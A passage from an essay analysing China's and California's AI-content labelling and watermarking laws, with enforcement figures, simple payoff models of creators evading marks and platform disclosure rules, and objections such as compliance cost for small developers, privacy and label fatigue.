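Yu reported that in the first four months, major AI services labelled more than 150 billion items. Platforms such as Douyin and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million. These are the regulator's own preliminary figures, and they don't measure how much AI content went unlabelled. People never post most of what they generate, so the gap between the two numbers isn't evidence of evasion.

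The regulator was already enforcing the rules against services in late 2025, when its targets included missing visible and hidden labels, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). In April 2026 it found that three ByteDance products, including the video editor Jianying, had not effectively implemented the labels. Reuters reported that the regulator penalised those responsible but gave no details. Less than three months earlier, Yu had named two other ByteDance services, Doubao and Douyin, as examples of successful labelling, so a company can evidently label billions of items in one product and fail to label effectively in another.

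The regulator has also acted against people who post AI content, penalising 13,421 accounts and removing more than 543,000 items in its February campaign. A broader campaign had removed 5.61 million items by September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), but it also covered impersonation, violent content and harm to minors. Neither total shows how many people the regulator punished only for leaving off a label. Someone who posts an unlabelled AI fabrication of a disaster would probably have faced punishment in China even without a labelling rule.

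### What the two laws do to text

OpenAI watermarks text by default only in the EU. A student in Germany who asks ChatGPT for an essay and a picture therefore gets a hidden mark on both, while a student in California gets one only on the picture.

California's omission hasn't left all text there unmarked, however, because Google, Anthropic and xAI watermark their chatbots' text there too.

China's law covers text but would do little to stop a student from cheating with an AI-written essay. The student can delete the visible label, or copy the essay without the label if it appears only on the surrounding screen. Copying the text also leaves the metadata behind in the original file. Deleting the label may be illegal, but without a watermark the teacher has no easy way to show that the essay ever had one.

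Providers also lose little by obeying the law, because few users will leave a chatbot over a label they can delete in a second. In the model of two competing providers, this means almost nobody is marking-sensitive and both providers will label. The 150 billion labels therefore don't show that Chinese companies would accept a mark that exposed their customers. A law's effect depends as much on the kind of mark it requires as on whether it covers text.

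### How platform duties change the reward for evasion

Suppose an AI video earns its creator $100 if viewers think a person made it and $70 if it carries an AI label. If platforms ignore hidden marks, marked and unmarked videos both earn $100, and creators have no reason to avoid a mark.

Once California requires platforms to display the marks, a marked video will earn $70 and an unmarked one will still earn $100. Viewers will learn more, but creators will gain $30 by using a generator that doesn't mark its output. The requirement therefore strengthens the motive to evade marks unless unmarked AI content also faces some consequence.

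China's "suspected" flag can supply the missing part. Suppose flagged videos earn only $40, because viewers distrust them or the platform recommends them less. If the platform catches a share q of unmarked AI videos, a creator who evades the mark earns on average

100(1 − q) + 40q = 100 − 60q.

That is more than $70 only if q is below one half. Honest labelling therefore earns more if the platform catches more than half of evaders, even though many still get through. If a flag reduced earnings only to $60, the platform would have to catch more than three-quarters. Neither law tells platforms to show flagged videos to fewer people, so the loss from a flag depends on viewers and the platform's own policy.

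Providers benefit too, because creators have less reason to leave a generator that marks its videos when unmarked videos earn no more. But human creators lose $60 on each video the platform wrongly flags, or an average of 60 cents a video if it wrongly flags 1% of them. They need a quick way to appeal, such as sending in the original recording.

A duty on platforms does not cover an essay that a student hands to a teacher or a report that a consultant emails to a client. It works best for images and video, where providers already have the least reason to resist marking.

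### When would a platform require disclosure by itself?

In the model by Wu and colleagues, a platform requires creators to declare AI work only if doing so raises the platform's profit. Each creator makes one item. Human work has quality 1 and costs c, while AI work has quality v and costs a fraction δ of c. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue.

Viewers value labelled AI work at a fraction f of its quality. This fraction is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, because some audiences mind AI much more than others. The platform detects concealed AI with probability β. A creator it catches pays a penalty p, and viewers' valuation falls further, by a factor k. The creator compares three payoffs:

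- **No AI:** (1 − r) − c
- **AI, declared:** (1 − r)fv − δc
- **AI, concealed:** (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Using the values in the paper's charts (r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8), suppose a human-made video brings in $100 and AI matches its quality at half the cost. A creator whose viewers value labelled AI work at 60% earns $20 without AI, $17 by declaring AI use and about $23 by concealing it. A $10 penalty for concealment reduces the $23 to about $19, so the creator makes the video without AI. A creator whose viewers value labelled AI work at 90% declares AI use even without a penalty, earning $38 instead of $33.

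The platform can instead require no declarations and simply label the AI content it detects. With the same settings, the formulas give these results:

| Quality of AI work (human work = 1) | Human-made share without the rule | Human-made share with it | Change in platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67% | 80% | +4% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 32% | −2% |

Compulsory disclosure discourages creators from using AI. This raises the average quality of what viewers see when AI work is somewhat worse than human work, but lowers it when AI work is much better. In both cases viewers see less unlabelled AI content, but creators as a group earn less.

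Wu and colleagues also write that disclosure is counterproductive when AI quality is low, but their formulas don't support this. At a quality of 0.8 the platform gains, and below about 0.64 nobody uses AI, so the rule makes no difference.

The model measures success by the platform's profit. It includes no separate benefit to viewers from knowing what they are watching, so it can't show that a mandate would be a mistake where AI work is very good. It also assumes that human creators whose work is wrongly flagged as AI-made can clear themselves at no cost.

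Under a disclosure rule, once AI work is good enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit, since it exposes popular videos as AI-made. This result matters a great deal for a law like China's, because a platform that must flag only what it detects then has a reason to keep a poor detector. A regulator could counter this by uploading a few hundred unmarked AI videos from ordinary accounts and fining platforms that flag too few. The FTC ran a similar test when it sent teenagers to try to buy violent games.

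### Objections to mandates

Small developers have a strong complaint about California's law. Someone who publishes an image generator from home now has the same marking duties as Google, including providing a checking tool that other software can call. Thirty days of non-compliance could cost $150,000, which would ruin a hobbyist but barely affect Google.

But if small services were exempt, using one would be the easiest way to get unmarked pictures. The law also lets a developer rely on another company's checking tool, and free watermarking software already exists. These options make compliance manageable for a small website that runs a model for its visitors. They help less when someone only publishes a model's files, because whoever downloads them can delete the watermarking code. Hosting sites may also remove harmless research models for fear of liability, although the ban applies only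 to what they host "knowingly". A fine that rose with revenue, as the EU's does, would remove much of the unfairness without creating an exemption.

People may also trust unmarked content too much. Californians, for example, may not realise that their law leaves out text. Careful wording on platforms can help. California will require platforms to say whether origin data is available, and "no origin data" is much safer than silence, which viewers may take to mean that the content is real. China's "suspected" flags go further, but their usefulness depends on how good the platform's detector is. Neither remedy is available for text in California, so false confidence is a serious objection there.

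The privacy objection is strongest against China's rules. When a user asks for an unlabelled picture, the provider must keep a record of it for six months, and the content number in the metadata could help officials trace a file to an account, which a satirist has good reason to fear. California's checking tools must not reveal personal information without the person's consent, and providers must not demand more of it than compliance requires. But California also requires a unique identifier and the time of creation, which a provider could match against its own logs if a court ordered it to. A mark could show that AI made a picture without containing either, so privacy is a reason to put less in the mark rather than to have no mandate.

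Finally, readers may ignore the labels. A month after the rules began, China's standards committee surveyed internet users and found that 76.4% had clearly noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. But the labels were new then, and people who say a label helps may still scroll past it. A better test would show people a feed and ask them afterwards which posts came from AI. The Morse code rhythm is especially likely to go unrecognised, since most listeners will hear only a few beeps until someone explains them.

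This objection applies less to hidden marks because they don't depend on everyone paying attention. A newspaper's picture editor can check a suspicious photo even if most readers never would, and a platform could let users filter out marked content. For these uses, a law needs to ensure that the mark survives and that people who want to check it can do so.
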